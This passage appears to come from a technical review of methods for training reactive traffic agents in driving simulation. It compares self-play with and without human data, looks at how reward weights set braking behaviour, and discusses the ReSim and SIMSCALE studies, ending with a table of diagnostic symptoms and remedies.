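| | Self-play, no human data | Self-play, 30 minutes of human data | Fine-tuned SMART, 52 days of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions in replayed traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Goal reached without a collision or leaving the road, replayed traffic | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
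| Collisions when one model drives everyone | 1.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

Training on half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share above 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. More human data didn't raise the realism score further.

The comparison in the second row favors self-play because those agents receive their destination as an input and SMART, as CATK trains it, does not. Self-play's lead in collisions also depends on the scenes. In the 200 scenes where the ego vehicle's path crossed others most often, the at-fault rate was 2.6% for self-play with 30 minutes of human data, 2.7% for the fine-tuned SMART and 4.9% for self-play alone. Human data still helped self-play in this difficult traffic, but self-play with human data lost most of its advantage over the fine-tuned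 SMART.

None of these tests forced the ego vehicle to depart from the log. In the replay tests, the trained policy drove the ego vehicle while all other vehicles followed the log, which measures how well the policy avoids other cars. Anyone who wants to use the policy for surrounding agents would need to test it in the car behind the ego vehicle while a separate program makes the ego vehicle cut in.

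Another comparison suggests that agents' collision rates depend on whom they train with. Policies trained only among replayed road users had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than any self-play policy, but the rate was 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. A developer whose agents will face outside driving software should probably include some externally controlled vehicles in training.

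### Whose response a reward produces

A reward gives agents an incentive to avoid the ego vehicle in situations where the log has no example to copy. But the developer's choice of reward then partly determines how often and how hard the agents brake.

In this self-play system, each tenth of a second of delay multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.99. For a follower five seconds from its goal, that value is 0.605. If braking for a merge delays the follower by one second, the value falls to 0.547, a loss of about 0.06. The penalty for a crash is 1, so if we ignore what happens after a crash, braking increases the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about six percentage points. Doubling the crash penalty would halve that threshold. Neither threshold comes from measurements of people.

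The effect is visible in the trained agents. Agents trained without human data rushed, finishing in 38 steps on average, while those trained with it took 64. Without human data, agents were an average of 13.3 m from the recorded driver's position along the direction of travel, and adding the data reduced this to 5.6 m. The cautious and aggressive agents in Distelzweig and colleagues' tests show the effect more directly, since only their reward weights differ.

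Adding human data makes the agents behave more like people, but only to the extent that the frozen model does. That model learned by behaviour cloning, so if its log came from the earlier example with courteous and assertive followers, it would brake after 87.5% of cut-ins, and the penalty would move agents towards that figure instead of the correct 57.5%. The frozen model is also extrapolating in very close cut-ins, where a reward is most useful.

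Some leading Waymo entries use the realism score as the reward, which avoids inventing a driving style. But this again rewards agents for resembling the log, so it gives no training signal for reactions the log doesn't contain.

### Simulated ego manoeuvres

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added bad driving to a video world model's training data to cover a wider range of ego behavior. The data included about 4 million clips of real driving and 88,000 from the CARLA simulator. In some of the simulated clips, a competent program drove the ego vehicle. In others, its steering and speed were chosen at random from fixed sets, which led to collisions and trips off the road.

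Random ego actions also rule out hidden common causes of the ego's actions and the other drivers' responses, although Yang and colleagues chose them for a different reason. The data collected with random actions therefore show the true effect of an intervention, but only on CARLA's simulated drivers.

The published tests of ReSim measure whether the ego vehicle in the video follows its command. On recorded Waymo paths, the error was 0.86 when the model was trained with the CARLA clips and 1.18 without them, compared with 0.58 for real video. The lower error makes a forced cut-in easier to test because the ego vehicle is more likely to carry it out, but it doesn't show that the car behind responds better. ReSim also receives four seconds of the ego path in advance, so it needs the identical-prefix check.

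*SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) created training data for planners by moving the ego vehicle up to 20 m along the road and 2 m to the side from its recorded position. Other cars followed the IDM, so they could respond. A substitute expert then supplied a good path from the new position, and the team rendered the scene as camera images and mixed it with real data. One substitute retrieved a human path leading back towards the log. The other was PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan comparisons, and its paths usually helped more as the amount of simulated data grew. Paths leading back to the log seem to limit what a planner can learn, much as they do in CATK.

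The team also compared training with reactive and non-reactive traffic. On a set of difficult scenes, one planner scored 38.3 without simulated data, 43.7 after training on 141,000 scenes with non-reactive traffic, and 44.4 after training on 120,000 with reactive traffic. A larger version scored 41.9, 45.6 and 46.7. Reactive traffic gave slightly better results from fewer scenes, but most of the improvement came from putting the ego vehicle in unfamiliar positions.

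Tian and colleagues trained the ego vehicle, so their scores don't measure how surrounding agents behave. A developer could use the same scenes to train the car behind, but the IDM's response would then be treated as correct. When a vehicle merges 10 m ahead at the same speed, the IDM brakes at the physical limit.

### More logs or different logs

Collecting more passive logs is the simplest way to widen the range of situations in the training data, and logs from motorway ramps add more merges per hour. But more data doesn't improve every response, as SimNet's test with a stationary car showed.

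More of the same data can't remove a hidden common cause either. In the courteous-driver example, going from 1,000 logged cut-ins to 100,000 would shrink the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to 0.2, but the estimate would stay at the wrong value, 87.5%, because ego drivers would still choose courteous followers.

A new log can help if it differs from earlier ones in what it records or in how the ego vehicle chose its actions. Cameras might capture the nod or the tail light that earlier logs left out. Recordings of driverless cars could also help if they include everything the software used to choose each manoeuvre, since the data would then contain the causes of the ego vehicle's actions. The Waymo recordings in the self-play study, however, came from cars driven by people.

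The most direct remedy is to train on data in which someone deliberately varied the ego manoeuvre. BranchDrive provides such data, but again with simulated traffic. For human responses, the closest examples are experiments such as the left-turn study and the field trial in which people followed an automated car. Researchers designed these experiments to measure behaviour, and the resulting datasets are tiny by machine-learning standards.

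The dataset may not need to be large. If 200 people each faced one nine-second cut-in in a driving simulator, they would produce 30 minutes of data, the same amount that changed the self-play agents so much. It is not known whether 30 minutes of responses to assigned cut-ins would correct the braking rate, and a developer would have to keep some drivers' data out of training to test this.

Before choosing any of these methods, a tester should work out which fault the agents have:

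| Symptom in the test | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wander or collide even when the ego vehicle follows its log, and get worse over time | Drift | CATK or other closed-loop training |
| The follower holds its speed when the ego vehicle brakes at an ordinary distance | Causal confusion, often copying its own last action | Hide past motion in part of the training data; add more varied scenes |
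| Responses are good at gaps common in the log and poor at closer ones | Lack of support | Logs with more merging; self-play; simulated ego manoeuvres |
| Agents match logged cut-ins but yield more often than people do in an experiment | Hidden common cause | Data with assigned ego manoeuvres; logs that record the missing cue |
| Traffic is good when the model drives everyone and poor when the ego vehicle replays its log | Dependence on controlling the ego vehicle | Include externally controlled vehicles in training |
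| Agents react before the ego paths separate | Anticipation leakage | Remove the future ego path and any instructions from the agents' inputs |
| Reactions always begin at the next replanning step | Replanning interval too long | Replan more often, then check for drift again |
| Yielding changes sharply with the reward weights | The reward is setting the driving style | Add human data and adjust the weights to match an experiment |
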